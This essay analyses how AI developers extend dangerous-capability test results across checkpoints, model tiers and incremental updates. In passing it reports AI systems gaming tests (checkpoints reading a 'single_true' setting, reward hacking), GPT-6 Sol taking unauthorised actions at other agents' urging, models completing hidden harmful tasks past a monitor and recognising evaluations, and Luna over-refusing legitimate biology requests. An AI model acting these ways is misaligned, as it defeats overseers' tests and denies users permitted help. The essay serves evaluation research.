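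Irregular, an AI security company, tested Astra without public internet access. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, but Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. The two sets of tests used different targets, so the results do not contradict each other, but they show why failure in one setup is poor evidence that the model lacks the ability.

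### Tests on near-final checkpoints

A developer can save time before a release by testing a late checkpoint and arguing that the results also apply to the finished model. OpenAI did this for o1 in December 2024. According to *Scope of testing*, a section of the o1 system card, OpenAI ran its dangerous-capability tests and external red teaming (attempts by experts to provoke harmful behaviour) on a near-final checkpoint, and ran its ordinary safety tests on the release version.

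OpenAI justified applying the earlier results by saying that the base model had not changed and that the later post-training brought only incremental improvements, including better formatting and instruction-following. The first reason is weak, because o1 owed much of its advantage over earlier models to post-training. The second is stronger, since a short round of such training probably adds little dangerous knowledge. But as the 30-command example shows, better formatting can greatly increase success on long tasks. OpenAI could have checked for this by rerunning some of its automated agent tests on the release version.

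The practice drew criticism in April 2025. The Financial Times reported on 11 April that OpenAI had recently given testers only days to evaluate new models, citing eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Testers had six months for GPT-4, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*. The Decoder reports that a former technical employee called it bad practice to test checkpoints that the company would go on developing. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models, and pointed to efficiency gains from automated testing.

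If the checkpoints were nearly identical, OpenAI's reply answers much of the criticism about checkpoints, but outsiders cannot verify that they were without results from both versions. The reply also does not address whether a few days is long enough for good elicitation. Version 2 of OpenAI's framework, published four days after the report, does not clearly require repeating automated tests on the final weights.

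Evaluators still test checkpoints. SecureBio evaluated Astra on a pre-release checkpoint and a helpful-only one, and some of its published scores come from each. A checkpoint can also score too high. In a protein-binding test that OpenAI has since retired, the model had to identify which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target. Some interim checkpoints found the phrase "single_true" in a test environment setting and inferred that only one candidate was correct.

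For some risks, testing even the last checkpoint is too late. METR spent three weeks testing gpt-5-thinking for dangers such as sabotage of AI research. These dangers can arise from internal use or theft of the weights, so METR noted that the best time to add safeguards would already have passed when it received access. It recommended assessing such risks before or during training, with a margin for further progress.

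METR applied a margin of this kind to its own conclusions, which it expected to hold for further improvements no greater than the step from o3 to gpt-5-thinking. A developer testing a checkpoint could likewise state in advance how much improvement would still leave its results valid, then run a few automated tests on the finished model to check whether it is within that limit.

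## Can a smaller model rely on a larger model's results?

Developers sometimes apply one model's results to another, as well as a checkpoint's results to the finished model. The best-documented case is OpenAI's release on 22 September 2026 of GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper alternative to Astra, and GPT-6 Luna, the fastest and cheapest tier. OpenAI published its assessment of the two models as an appendix to Astra's system card. It rated both High in biology and cybersecurity, but below Critical in cybersecurity and below High in AI self-improvement. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Sol against the Critical threshold in biology but did not test Luna, because Luna had scored lower than an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on every test for the High threshold.

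### The biology tests

Sol and Luna took the same four tests of laboratory knowledge as Astra. The table also includes the scores OpenAI reported for GPT-5.6 Sol in that model's system card.

| Test | Score that indicates possible High capability | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.5% | 50.6% | 49.1% |
| Errors in published lab protocols | 54% | 43.5% | 44.4% | 34.9% |
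| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 80% | 84.1% or lower | 79.2% | 69.2% |
| Errors in unpublished lab protocols | 36.4% | 48.0% | 45.3% | 38.6% |

GPT-5.6 Terra, the tier between Sol and Luna, scored 84.1% on the tacit knowledge test once OpenAI accounted for refusals, the highest score in its family.

GPT-6 Sol and Luna each passed only two of the four tests, and Luna missed the other two by 19 and 11 points. OpenAI still treated both as High. When Astra passed three of the four, OpenAI called its High rating a precaution. OpenAI doesn't separately explain the rating for a model that passes two, but notes that Sol and Luna's ratings match those of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna. If the ratings are too high, the result is some unnecessary safeguards on two cheap models.

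The Critical threshold concerns help for experts who want to create new and highly dangerous threats, so its tests involve biological design and prediction. In the one that the previous section did not describe, the model predicts how well altered shells of a virus used in gene therapy will package their contents. OpenAI reports these results:

| Test | Indicative Critical score | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra | GPT-6 Sol |
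|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packaging of altered virus shells | 0.600 | 0.529 | 0.528 | 0.534 |
| Effects of mutations on a human protein | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.273 |
| Cell entry by bat coronaviruses | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.463 |
| Virus evolution (lower is better) | 9.40 | 11.35 | 12.58 | 12.9 |

No model reached the indicative score on any test. OpenAI could not have exempted GPT-6 Sol by the standard it applied to Luna, because GPT-6 Sol scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on the test about errors in published protocols. The scores were 44.4% and 43.5%, a difference of one question out of 108.

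### Cybersecurity and self-improvement

Astra could not serve as the reference model for ruling out Critical cybersecurity capability because Astra is itself Critical, and a model weaker than Astra could still be over the threshold.

Sol and Luna are a long way behind Astra, though. OpenAI built an internal version of ExploitBench from software flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra succeeded on 31.5% of the challenges, Sol on 5.5% and Luna on none. Sandbox Bench has 22 challenges that involve breaking software similar to the first layers of containment in OpenAI's systems. Astra solved 10, while Sol and Luna solved one each.

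GPT-5.6 Sol also solved one, and it is the more useful comparison because OpenAI had tested it directly for Critical capability. OpenAI had it search for flaws in browsers and other well-defended software in campaigns lasting several days. It found promising memory errors and built parts of attacks, but never completed one. OpenAI then applied this result to the smaller GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna, which had done worse on proxies such as hacking competitions.

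For the GPT-6 models, OpenAI relied on automated tests. GPT-6 Sol performed about as well as GPT-5.6 Sol, although the comparison depends partly on how many tokens each model may use. GPT-6 Luna did worse than GPT-6 Sol. The Safety Advisory Group considered this enough to recommend rating both GPT-6 models below Critical. Luna's rating therefore depends on both comparisons, because only GPT-5.6 Sol had been through the long campaigns. If GPT-6 Sol is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at sustained work in a way the automated tests miss, both ratings are less secure.

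The self-improvement ratings are simpler because Astra can serve as a reference. It fixed 78% of 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research experiments, still below the indicative score for High capability. Sol and Luna scored slightly lower than their GPT-5.6 predecessors on the same test. The appendix gives results for Sol and Luna on two of the five self-improvement tests that OpenAI ran on Astra.

### The rule and the case for it

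The reasoning behind Luna's exemption amounts to a general rule. If a model scores below a reference model on every proxy test, the developer assumes the model is below any threshold that the reference model has not reached.

Let D be a model's dangerous ability, T the threshold, and f the part of D that the proxy tests measure. Let u be the part they miss, so that D = f + u. The smaller model, S, crosses the threshold that the reference model, R, has not reached only if

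u_S − u_R > (f_R − f_S) + (T − D_R).

The rule fails only if the smaller model's advantage in unmeasured skills is larger than its disadvantage on the tests plus the reference model's distance from the threshold. The rule is therefore safest when the smaller model is much weaker on the tests and the reference model is far from the threshold. But as OpenAI stated it for Luna, the rule requires only that the smaller model score lower. It sets no minimum for how much lower, or for how far the reference model must be from the threshold.

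Such a rule is reasonable because language models that do well on one difficult test tend to do well on others, particularly when they come from the same developer and use similar training data. OpenAI ran five cybersecurity tests on the three GPT-6 models, which involved finding or exploiting flaws. Astra beat GPT-6 Sol on all five, and GPT-6 Sol beat Luna on four and tied with it on Sandbox Bench. When models rank in much the same order on several different tests, the smallest is unlikely to be the best at the dangerous task itself.

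Testing for Critical capability also takes a lot of expert time. The runs that established Astra's rating took many hours each, with experts supervising, and OpenAI is still refining its new biology tests with outside specialists. Confirming that Luna can't design a pathogen would take time away from testing models that might be able to. If a more capable model is already available with similar safeguards, most attackers have little reason to choose the weaker one, unless it is cheaper or easier to misuse.

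Requiring a lower score on every test also makes the rule fairly strict. If two equally capable models each have an even chance of scoring higher on any given test, and the tests are independent, the chance that one particular model scores lower on all four is 1/16, or about 6%. A model that is better than the reference would meet the rule even less often.

### Do the proxies track the danger?

OpenAI exempted Luna from tests of biological design because the model did badly at laboratory troubleshooting. Design and troubleshooting are different skills, and OpenAI's results show that models can rank differently on them.

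Astra beat both GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol on all four High-level tests if refusals count as correct answers. If OpenAI had used Astra as the reference, the rule would have exempted both of the other models from the Critical tests. But GPT-6 Sol did slightly better than Astra on virus packaging and cell entry. GPT-5.6 Sol did clearly better than Astra on virus evolution and came closer to the indicative Critical score (1.95 away, compared with 3.18 for Astra).

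The rule would still have given the right answer in each case, since neither model reached a Critical score. On cell entry, GPT-6 Sol beat Astra by about 0.01, but Astra was 0.30 below the Critical threshold, so the inference held even though the ranking was wrong. That margin will shrink as models get closer to Critical, and OpenAI will need better evidence that troubleshooting scores predict design ability.

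In cybersecurity, the gap has already closed quickly. GPT-5.6 Sol could build parts of an attack on hardened software but could not finish one. OpenAI thought the main obstacle was judgment about which leads to pursue and how to develop them. Astra, released less than two months after the July version of GPT-5.6 Sol went on sale, completed such attacks by itself.

The proxies are weakest for specialised models. ESM-2, an openly available model trained on protein sequences, cannot answer laboratory questions, so it would score zero on all four High-level tests. Yet a simple method based on ESM-2 scores 0.288 on the virus packaging test, more than half of Astra's 0.528. On a DNA design test that OpenAI has since retired, Astra's designs beat those of Ledidi, a free design program, in only 11.3% of tasks. These results show that a narrow system can do well at biological design without any of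 the general knowledge that the proxies measure, though neither ESM-2 nor Ledidi is dangerous in itself. The rule is reasonable for Luna, a general-purpose model with the same types of training data as its siblings, but it would be a poor way to clear a small model trained specifically on viral genomes.

### Refusals and unequal elicitation

The comparison is fair only if testers elicit the smaller model's capabilities as fully as they did the reference model's. Refusals can lower the smaller model's scores on every test at once and hide what it can do, in which case requiring it to score lower on all of them gives no protection.

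On the tacit knowledge test, for example, Astra's score before correction for refusals was below Luna's 69.2%. Without that correction, Astra, the flagship, would appear weaker than Luna, the smallest tier.

OpenAI does not state whether it corrected Luna's biology scores. It warns that some of Luna's high scores for resisting misuse may reflect a broader tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones. On a separate set of harmless biology prompts, Luna refused about 4% and GPT-5.6 Sol about 1%. A three-point difference in refusals would not explain gaps of six to nine points on the High-level tests, but those tests contain more sensitive questions, on which the difference could be larger. Publishing both raw and corrected scores for Luna would show whether refusals explain the gaps.

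Outside testing was unequal too. SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra with and without refusals, and Irregular tested Astra's hacking skills. The appendix on GPT-6 Sol and Luna reports no outside tests of their dangerous capabilities. Outside testers sometimes find abilities that a developer's standard tests miss, and they had more chances to do so with the larger models.

Memorised answers can also distort a comparison. In one task on the public version of ExploitBench, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then exploited a different historical flaw it had memorised. A large model has probably memorised more of these details than a small one, which can exaggerate its lead on old problems. If so, a small model with equal skill at new problems could still score below the reference and be judged less dangerous. This makes OpenAI's internal version, which uses recent flaws, a better proxy.

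### How large a difference is real?

Two equally capable models will rarely get identical scores. Suppose the reference model answers 45% of 100 questions correctly and the smaller one answers 39%. The standard error of the difference, a measure of how much it would typically vary by chance, is

√(0.45 × 0.55/100 + 0.39 × 0.61/100) ≈ 0.07,

or about 7 percentage points. The observed gap of 6 points is smaller than that. If the two models were equally good, the smaller one would trail by at least this much about one time in five.

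The same calculation can be applied to Luna and GPT-5.6 Sol, treating each score as one attempt at each question:

| Test | Questions | GPT-5.6 Sol's lead | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 6.4 points | 3.9 points |
| Errors in published lab protocols | 108 | 8.6 points | 6.6 points |
| Errors in unpublished lab protocols | 156 | 9.4 points | 5.6 points |

None of the three gaps reaches two standard errors, a common threshold for treating a difference as real. But if the models were equally good and the tests independent, gaps this large on all three would occur well under 1% of the time. Luna is therefore probably weaker than GPT-5.6 Sol at laboratory troubleshooting, and noise is a smaller problem for Luna's exemption than the choice of proxies.

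A developer could reduce the noise by running each model several times and comparing results question by question, because both models are given the same easy and hard questions. It could also require a minimum gap between their scores, much as the EU Code of Practice requires a safety margin on top of lower scores for "similarly safe or safer" models.

Adding more tests makes the developer more likely to catch a dangerous model, but it also makes a harmless model more likely to beat the reference on one test by luck. The developer must then either run the expensive tests or explain why the result doesn't warrant them. GPT-6 Sol's one-question lead over GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, would trigger the expensive tests but provide little information.

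### Which GPT-5.6 Sol?

The reference model has to be a particular version. In August 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna in ChatGPT but kept the July versions in Codex and ChatGPT Work. It rated the August versions High in biology and cybersecurity as well. But its explanation of Luna's exemption refers only to "GPT-5.6 Sol", without specifying the version. The Astra card also warns that scores for earlier models may come from later versions and differ from those published at launch.

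The questions may have changed as well. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card lists 350 questions for the virology test, and its Astra card lists 322. OpenAI may have retested GPT-5.6 Sol on the shorter set, which would make the comparison sound, but it does not say so. It could clear this up in one line by giving the version, the question set and the test date.

### Results that do not carry over

A lower capability score is no evidence that a model's safeguards are as good as the reference model's. OpenAI tested the GPT-6 models with prompts designed to get around their refusals, without the additional filters it uses in its products. For the most severe biological requests, Astra refused 98.2% of the attacks, Sol 81.3% and Luna 73.0%. For cybersecurity, Luna refused more than Sol, at 87.5% compared with 79.8%.

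A model's tendency to act against instructions does not follow size either. In one test, OpenAI placed a message board where a model might find it, with messages that appeared to come from fellow agents and encouraged unauthorised actions. In runs where the model found the board, GPT-6 Sol took such an action 11% of the time, while Astra and Luna never did. OpenAI was right to measure these properties separately for each model, because a developer that applied the larger model's safety results to Sol would have missed its failures.

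### Claude's small tiers in 2025

In 2025, Anthropic faced the opposite problem of deciding whether a smaller model needed the same stronger protection as a larger one. In May it released Claude Opus 4 under the ASL-3 Standard as a precaution, because it could not clearly rule out the level of weapons risk that the standard addresses. It released the smaller Sonnet 4 on the same day under the less demanding ASL-2 Standard.

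By autumn, Anthropic had raised the protections for its middle tier, applying ASL-3 to Sonnet 4.5. It applied ASL-2 to the smaller Haiku 4.5, saying that the model posed only limited risks of helping to produce chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

If a larger model requires ASL-3, its results can't establish that a smaller one is safe with ASL-2, because the smaller model could be slightly less capable and still exceed the threshold. The smaller model needs its own evidence. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card*, for example, includes automated biology tests for both ASL-3 and ASL-4. OpenAI also tested Luna directly against its High threshold, but reached a more cautious conclusion than Anthropic did.

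These releases also show that a tier's name is a poor basis for deciding what to test. Sonnet went from ASL-2 to ASL-3 in about four months. A rule that exempted "Sonnet-class" models because Sonnet 4 was below the threshold would have wrongly exempted the next major version.

### Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5

Anthropic now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers significant help with known weapons, and CB-2 covers help with new ones. In its Transparency Hub model summaries, Anthropic (2026) treats Haiku 5.5, released in October 2026, as meeting CB-1. The smallest Claude tier went from ASL-2 to the stronger protections in a year.

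Anthropic used only automated tests to assess Haiku 5.5's biological abilities because the model was not at the frontier. It skipped the tests with human experts and participants that it runs on stronger models. On four tests related to CB-1, Haiku 5.5 scored about as high as Sonnet 5 or higher, but below Opus 5. Anthropic estimated that Haiku 5.5 was less capable than several larger models that had not reached CB-2, so it concluded that Haiku 5.5 had not reached CB-2 either.

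In one exception, Haiku 5.5 beat both Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 on part of a test that involved predicting the properties of RNA sequences. A strict version of the rule would have ended the comparison there and required more tests. Anthropic instead looked at whether the model could use the skill. Haiku 5.5 struggled to design new sequences from its predictions and to complete long research tasks, so Anthropic did not think it could do much of an expert's work. This is a sensible reading of a single odd result, but it relies on a judgment about which results matter instead of a rule that outsiders could check.

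The comparison was closer for Sonnet 5.5, released in September. Anthropic combines many tests into a capability index, on which Sonnet 5.5 scored 167.93 and Opus 5.5 scored 169.12. Anthropic found Sonnet 5.5 "broadly similar to or less capable than" Opus 5.5 at automated AI research, and applied to it the conclusion that Opus 5.5 had not crossed the higher threshold. The summary gives no margin of error for the index. Because the models are so close, the conclusion for Sonnet 5.5 depends almost entirely on how far Opus 5.5 was from the threshold.

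An overall comparison can also hide important differences, such as Model 2's large lead over Mythos 5 at substituting for researchers. Anthropic describes Sonnet 5.5 as less capable than Opus 5.5 on most tests, so it could have been better on some relevant ones.

Sonnet 5.5's biology results are further evidence that lower-level tests don't reliably predict higher-level abilities. The model scored close to Opus 5.5 on three tests for CB-1, but Anthropic estimated that it was much less able to help develop new weapons. Relying on those tests here would have overestimated the danger. Anthropic released Sonnet 5.5 with the filters it had used for Opus 5, rather than the broader restrictions on biology research it uses for Opus 5.5.

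Anthropic has made similar comparisons for its more capable models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 describes the model as the most capable Sonnet but not an advance on the Opus and Mythos classes. A month later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 compared Opus 5 with Fable 5, then the company's most capable generally available model. Anthropic later assessed Haiku 5.5 against models including Opus 5. Each comparison may be sound, but an error in assessing the strongest model could affect the assessments of all the models below it.

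Anthropic does not extend the argument to misalignment, because a less capable model can still act in ways the company did not intend. It therefore assessed Haiku 5.5 separately. In one test, the model had to complete a harmful side task without alerting a monitor that could not read its reasoning. Haiku 5.5 succeeded 6% of the time and Opus 5.5 49%. Part of the difference came from Haiku 5.5 declining to try, a behaviour that further training could change even if the model's abilities stayed the same.

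### Gemini Flash

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025) most plainly states the case for relying on a larger model's results. The company had tested Gemini 3 Pro and found that it reached none of the Critical Capability Levels. It relied on those results for Flash because Flash was less capable than Pro, and the results gave it confidence that Flash was unlikely to reach any of the levels.

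The second condition improves on ranking the models alone because it requires the larger model's results to leave enough room for error. Google DeepMind had also built Flash from Pro, which makes a large unexpected difference less likely. But the card gives no dangerous-capability scores for Flash and does not list the proxies on which it trailed Pro, so readers have to take both conditions on trust. OpenAI's tables at least let readers find reversals in the ranking.

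Google had signalled this approach earlier in 2025, when a spokesperson told Fortune that it would publish a fuller safety report "once per model family". An AI governance expert objected that this could leave out versions fine-tuned for coding or cybersecurity, which may behave very differently from the original. The objection is weaker for an ordinary Flash model, but a family-wide report would be inadequate for those specialised versions.

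The reference model has since changed from a Pro model to a Flash model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite*, a model card from July 2026, refers to the evaluation of Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in February. A five-month-old Pro model may no longer be strong enough as an upper limit for a newer and larger Flash model. By August, Google DeepMind had assessed Gemini 3.7 Flash separately and found that it reached no Tracked or Critical Capability Level. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* then used 3.7 Flash as the reference for its successor, on the grounds that the new version had no meaningful new capabilities.

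How Google DeepMind has applied the inference to Gemini 4 is less clear. On 23 November 2026, its *Model cards* page listed Gemini 4 Argon but not Gemini 4 Carbon, available to selected users since 28 October, or Gemini 4 Neon, released on 18 November. The independent tester Artificial Analysis had scored Carbon nine points above Argon on its general index, so Google DeepMind could not clear Carbon by arguing that it was weaker than Argon. It could use Carbon as the reference for Neon only if it had assessed Carbon first.

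## When do small updates add up to a new model?

Comparisons with a reference model get harder when a developer updates its models every few weeks. Each update changes little, so the developer has a reasonable case for skipping a full assessment. But the changes accumulate, and after a year the model may be much more dangerous than the last version anyone assessed in full.

### A circular exemption

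OpenAI exempts updates that don't bring "unexpectedly significant" gains. Like any rule of this kind, the exemption is circular, because someone has to test an update to find out whether it needs testing. If nobody tests it, a large gain can go unnoticed and the update stays exempt.

The word "unexpectedly" also causes a problem over a series of updates. If staff expect each update to add a few points to a model's score, no single update is unexpected, even if the total gain is very large. Staff also need evidence to judge whether an update has a plausible chance of reaching a threshold.

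One option is to predict from the training how much more capable an update will make a model. A week of training on a friendlier tone probably won't teach a model to hack, while a month of reinforcement learning on programming tasks might. Such predictions take almost no effort, but they can be badly wrong. For example, OpenAI underestimated the unreleased model that broke into Hugging Face.

### What preliminary tests can miss

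The other option is a preliminary test that takes little enough effort to run on every update. Suppose 5 in 100 updates bring a dangerous gain, and the test catches 90% of these and raises a false alarm on 10% of the rest. Out of 100 updates, it flags 4.5 + 9.5 = 14. The developer then carries out 14 full assessments instead of 100 and misses one dangerous update in every 200 releases.

That trade-off is reasonable if the misses are random, but often they won't be. A test that leaves out a skill will miss every update that improves that skill. Regular full assessments would help, even for models that the tests haven't flagged. OpenAI plans "periodic deeper dives" to validate its automated tests, but its framework sets no interval for them. The framework also requires the automated tests only for models it already covers, so on paper they don't help decide which models it should cover.

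Tests also become less informative as models improve. In August 2026, an updated GPT-5.6 Sol scored 97.06% on OpenAI's internal set of hacking challenges, so even a much better version could gain at most 2.94 points. Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested. OpenAI acknowledged in October that this makes some of its results a poorer guide to real use, according to 鲍's report for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*.

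A preliminary test of capability can also miss changes in a model's willingness to help. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes mixed changes in biological ability but no distinct jump. However, with OpenAI's external filters switched off, an early variant rarely refused requests for help with evading biosecurity screening, while earlier models tested in the same way had refused much more often. OpenAI then supplied a new variant that refused every request. The versions with full safeguards had refused throughout.

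### Five updates of four points

Even a perfect preliminary test can fail if the developer compares its results with the wrong model. Suppose a model scores 20 on a test of dangerous ability, the capability threshold is 35, and the developer carries out a full assessment whenever the score rises by at least 5 points. Each of the next five updates adds 4 points. If the developer compares each update only with the one before it, none of them triggers a full assessment, even though the score reaches 40.

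| Version | Score | Gain over previous version | Gain over last fully assessed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, fully assessed | 20 | | |
| Update 1 | 24 | 4 | 4 |
| Update 2 | 28 | 4 | 8: full assessment |
| Update 3 | 32 | 4 | 4 |
| Update 4 | 36 | 4 | 8: full assessment |
| Update 5 | 40 | 4 | 4 |

If the developer compares each update with the previous version, it never carries out a full assessment. The fourth update crosses the threshold, and by the fifth the score has doubled. If the developer instead compares each update with the last fully assessed model, the second update triggers an assessment. The fourth triggers another, which shows that the model is over the threshold.

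The second method limits the unassessed gain to less than 5 points, but even a gain that small can take a model past the threshold. If the original model had scored 24, the developer would have fully assessed the second update at 32 but not the third at 36. A trigger that shrinks near the threshold would prevent this. For example, the developer could reassess after any gain of more than half the remaining distance to the threshold. At 32 points the remaining distance is 3, so the 4-point gain to 36 would trigger a reassessment.

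Random variation makes drift harder to see. On a test with 108 questions, a rise from 20% to 24% is only about 0.7 standard errors. If a model's score rose by four percentage points in each of five updates, the developer could truthfully report each time that the new version showed no statistically significant improvement, even though the total rise, from 20% to 40%, is more than three standard errors.

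Comparing neighbouring versions can also suggest changes that aren't there. A model passes Firewall Evasion, one of OpenAI's simulated network attacks, if it succeeds at least once in 16 attempts. GPT-5.3 Codex passed, GPT-5.4 failed, GPT-5.5 passed and the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol failed. A developer that compared each model only with the one before it would report a loss, then a gain, then another loss. Recording every version's score on the same test would make both drift and noise easier to recognise.

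### The reference points developers use

Version 2 of Anthropic's policy compared each new model with the last fully assessed one, which is the safer method in the example. Under version 3.4, the standard for comparison can rise with each release. The main protection against small updates adding up is now the regular Risk Report, which covers every public model whether or not it has improved.

Anthropic often compares a new model with its strongest existing one. It concluded that Claude Opus 4.8 did not advance the frontier beyond Claude Mythos Preview, and it judged Claude Opus 5 against Claude Fable 5 in the same way. As long as Anthropic tests each update, this lets it notice if a series of small updates overtakes the strongest model.

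Google DeepMind's framework uses the last fully assessed version as the baseline for a new model. When the company cleared Gemini 3.8 Flash by comparing it with 3.7 Flash, 3.7 Flash was both the last fully assessed version and the previous version. Those two baselines differ only when the developer released the previous version without a full assessment.

OpenAI's framework doesn't specify what an incremental update should be compared with, although its footnote on derived models uses the parent. In practice, OpenAI appears to compare an update with the previous release, but it also compares many of the scores with fixed marks. These marks don't move with each release, so a model that scores 36 is over a mark of 35 whatever its predecessor scored. The risk that small changes add up unnoticed is therefore greatest where OpenAI skips the tests and relies on a model's similarity to an earlier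 one.

Amazon's 2025 framework requires new tests only after major updates, so a model that changes through a long run of minor updates might never be retested, even if they add up to a large change. Microsoft's six-month check would catch such changes.

### GPT-4.1

In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025) noted that AI companies normally publish safety reports with their models, and that GPT-4.1 beat some of OpenAI's existing models on certain tests, particularly in programming.

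OpenAI's reasoning is defensible if "frontier" means the company's most capable models. OpenAI already had stronger reasoning models, so GPT-4.1 probably added little to what an attacker could do. But programming overlaps with hacking, so OpenAI had more reason to publish evidence for its conclusion. The missing system card doesn't show that OpenAI skipped the dangerous-capability tests, but outsiders couldn't tell whether it had. The same was later true of gpt-5-main.

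TechCrunch's *OpenAI brings its GPT-4.1 models to ChatGPT* reports that paying users soon got GPT-4.1 and that GPT-4.1 mini replaced ChatGPT's previous small model. OpenAI's head of safety systems said that the safety considerations were substantial but different from those for a frontier model. OpenAI also launched a Safety Evaluations Hub and promised to publish its internal safety results more often.

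Regular publication makes it easier for outsiders to track a model's scores and spot drift, but it doesn't replace an explanation of why a particular model needed no dangerous-capability assessment. Critics later raised a similar complaint about GPT-5.4 Pro because the system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking did not cover it.

### Claude Opus 4.1

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025, less than three months after Opus 4, and described it as an incremental improvement in reasoning and instruction-following. Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) explains that its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require a new comprehensive assessment, because effective compute had not risen fourfold since Opus 4 and less than six months of improvements had accumulated. Opus 4.1 kept Opus 4's ASL-3 protections.

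This justification follows the written rule closely, but Anthropic's statement of compliance doesn't estimate the rise in effective compute, so readers can't tell whether Opus 4.1 was far below the fourfold threshold or just under it. Mowshowitz's *Opus 4.1 Is An Incremental Improvement* also quotes the coding platform Windsurf, which found an improvement of one standard deviation on its junior developer benchmark, so an update can be incremental overall and still improve noticeably at one kind of work.

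Anthropic ran automated tests in biology, autonomy and cybersecurity, although, as Mowshowitz notes, both the tests and the card itself were optional. Anthropic was right to run the tests, since they provide evidence that the exemption was correct, but the rule did not require it to test the next update.

Anthropic also shortened its other safety tests. It looked mainly for large, unexpected shifts in behaviour, using an AI auditor that held 1,160 simulated conversations with each model. Opus 4.1 cooperated with extreme misuse about 25% less often than Opus 4. It did slightly worse on some tests of reward hacking, in which a model games a task instead of doing it properly, and Anthropic thought the new model might be somewhat more likely than Opus 4 to cheat in real use.

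A check for large shifts will let a slight regression like this pass, which is reasonable for a single update. But four more updates that each made the model slightly worse could add up to a serious regression. Anthropic's rule at the time offered some protection against this, at least for capability. An Opus 4.2 released that October would still have been compared with Opus 4, and the six-month trigger was due in November anyway.

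### OpenAI's August and October updates

OpenAI described in detail which tests it repeated when it updated GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna for ChatGPT on 6 August 2026. In biology, it reran all four tests for the High threshold, and each model passed three. For the Critical threshold, it ran two of its three tests, on protein binding and DNA design, and no score was above the indicative mark. It skipped the third test, on the packaging of altered virus shells. Under OpenAI's majority rule, a high score on that test alone could not have changed the rating.

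The arithmetic is correct, but OpenAI has since retired the two tests it did run, so the August models have no score on the only one of the three that it still uses. The published results therefore don't show whether the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol would have done better on that test than the July version or GPT-6 Sol. Running a test can still help measure how models change over time, even when the result can't affect the current rating.

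In cybersecurity, OpenAI tested near-final checkpoints and applied the results to the released models, explaining that it had added no new training designed to advance hacking skills after those checkpoints. Those skills could still have improved, because general training in programming can improve them too. OpenAI rated both models below Critical because their measured abilities were similar to those of the July versions. It does not appear to have repeated the long searches for flaws in real software that it had used to test GPT-5.6 Sol for Critical capability.

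OpenAI ran no self-improvement tests. It reasoned that the updated Sol performed similarly to the July version on several tests of general intelligence, and that the July version was below High. These general tests served as a preliminary test, and the inference is sensible for one update. However, OpenAI gave no scores or margin and didn't mention Luna in its explanation. If OpenAI used the same argument for several updates, each time comparing the new model with the last, it would risk the drift in the example.

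On 7 October, OpenAI published a separate card, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), for another ChatGPT update, only 15 days after releasing the first versions of those two models. The card reports that OpenAI rated both updated models High in biology and cybersecurity and below High in self-improvement, and kept the same safeguards as for GPT-5.6.

OpenAI evidently reran at least some of the cybersecurity tests. On SEC-Bench Pro, the updated Sol scored 68.85%, a small gain over the September version's 66.3%, and the updated Luna scored 48.50%. On ExploitBench, Sol scored 82.62% and Luna 44.66%. The document gives no new scores for biological or self-improvement capability and no reason for carrying any results over from September, so it is unclear whether OpenAI followed its August approach in those areas.

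The card's refusal results do show which model OpenAI used as a reference point. On prompts about severe biological threats, the updated Sol responded safely 98.0% of the time, compared with 95.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The lower figure matches the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol; the July version had scored 94.3%. OpenAI was therefore comparing the new model with the one it replaced in ChatGPT. That comparison is natural for users, but a comparison with the July version, or with the September version of GPT-6 Sol, would be more informative for detecting drift. In this case the drift was toward better refusals at each step.

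### Version numbers and release dates

A model's name is a poor guide to how thoroughly its developer tested it. The August and October updates had no new version number, yet OpenAI reran several dangerous-capability tests on them. OpenAI published its assessment of GPT-6.1 Terra in the *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The next point release had its own full card, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (OpenAI, 2026), with tests in all three tracked areas. Mowshowitz notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) that one of the release's two models crossed a further threshold.

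An addendum can also report extensive testing. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), for a model specialised in the life sciences, lists eight biology tests, including the four that OpenAI now uses for the Critical threshold. OpenAI ran none of those four on GPT-6 Luna, a main tier of the family. The difference makes sense, because a model's training in biology is a much better reason to test it for biological design than its place in the product range.

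Anthropic's model names are no more reliable as a guide to which models need their own risk assessment. Opus 4.8 was a point release, but Anthropic tested it for risks from chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research and misalignment. Opus 5 got a new whole number, although Anthropic had already released a model that was more capable overall.

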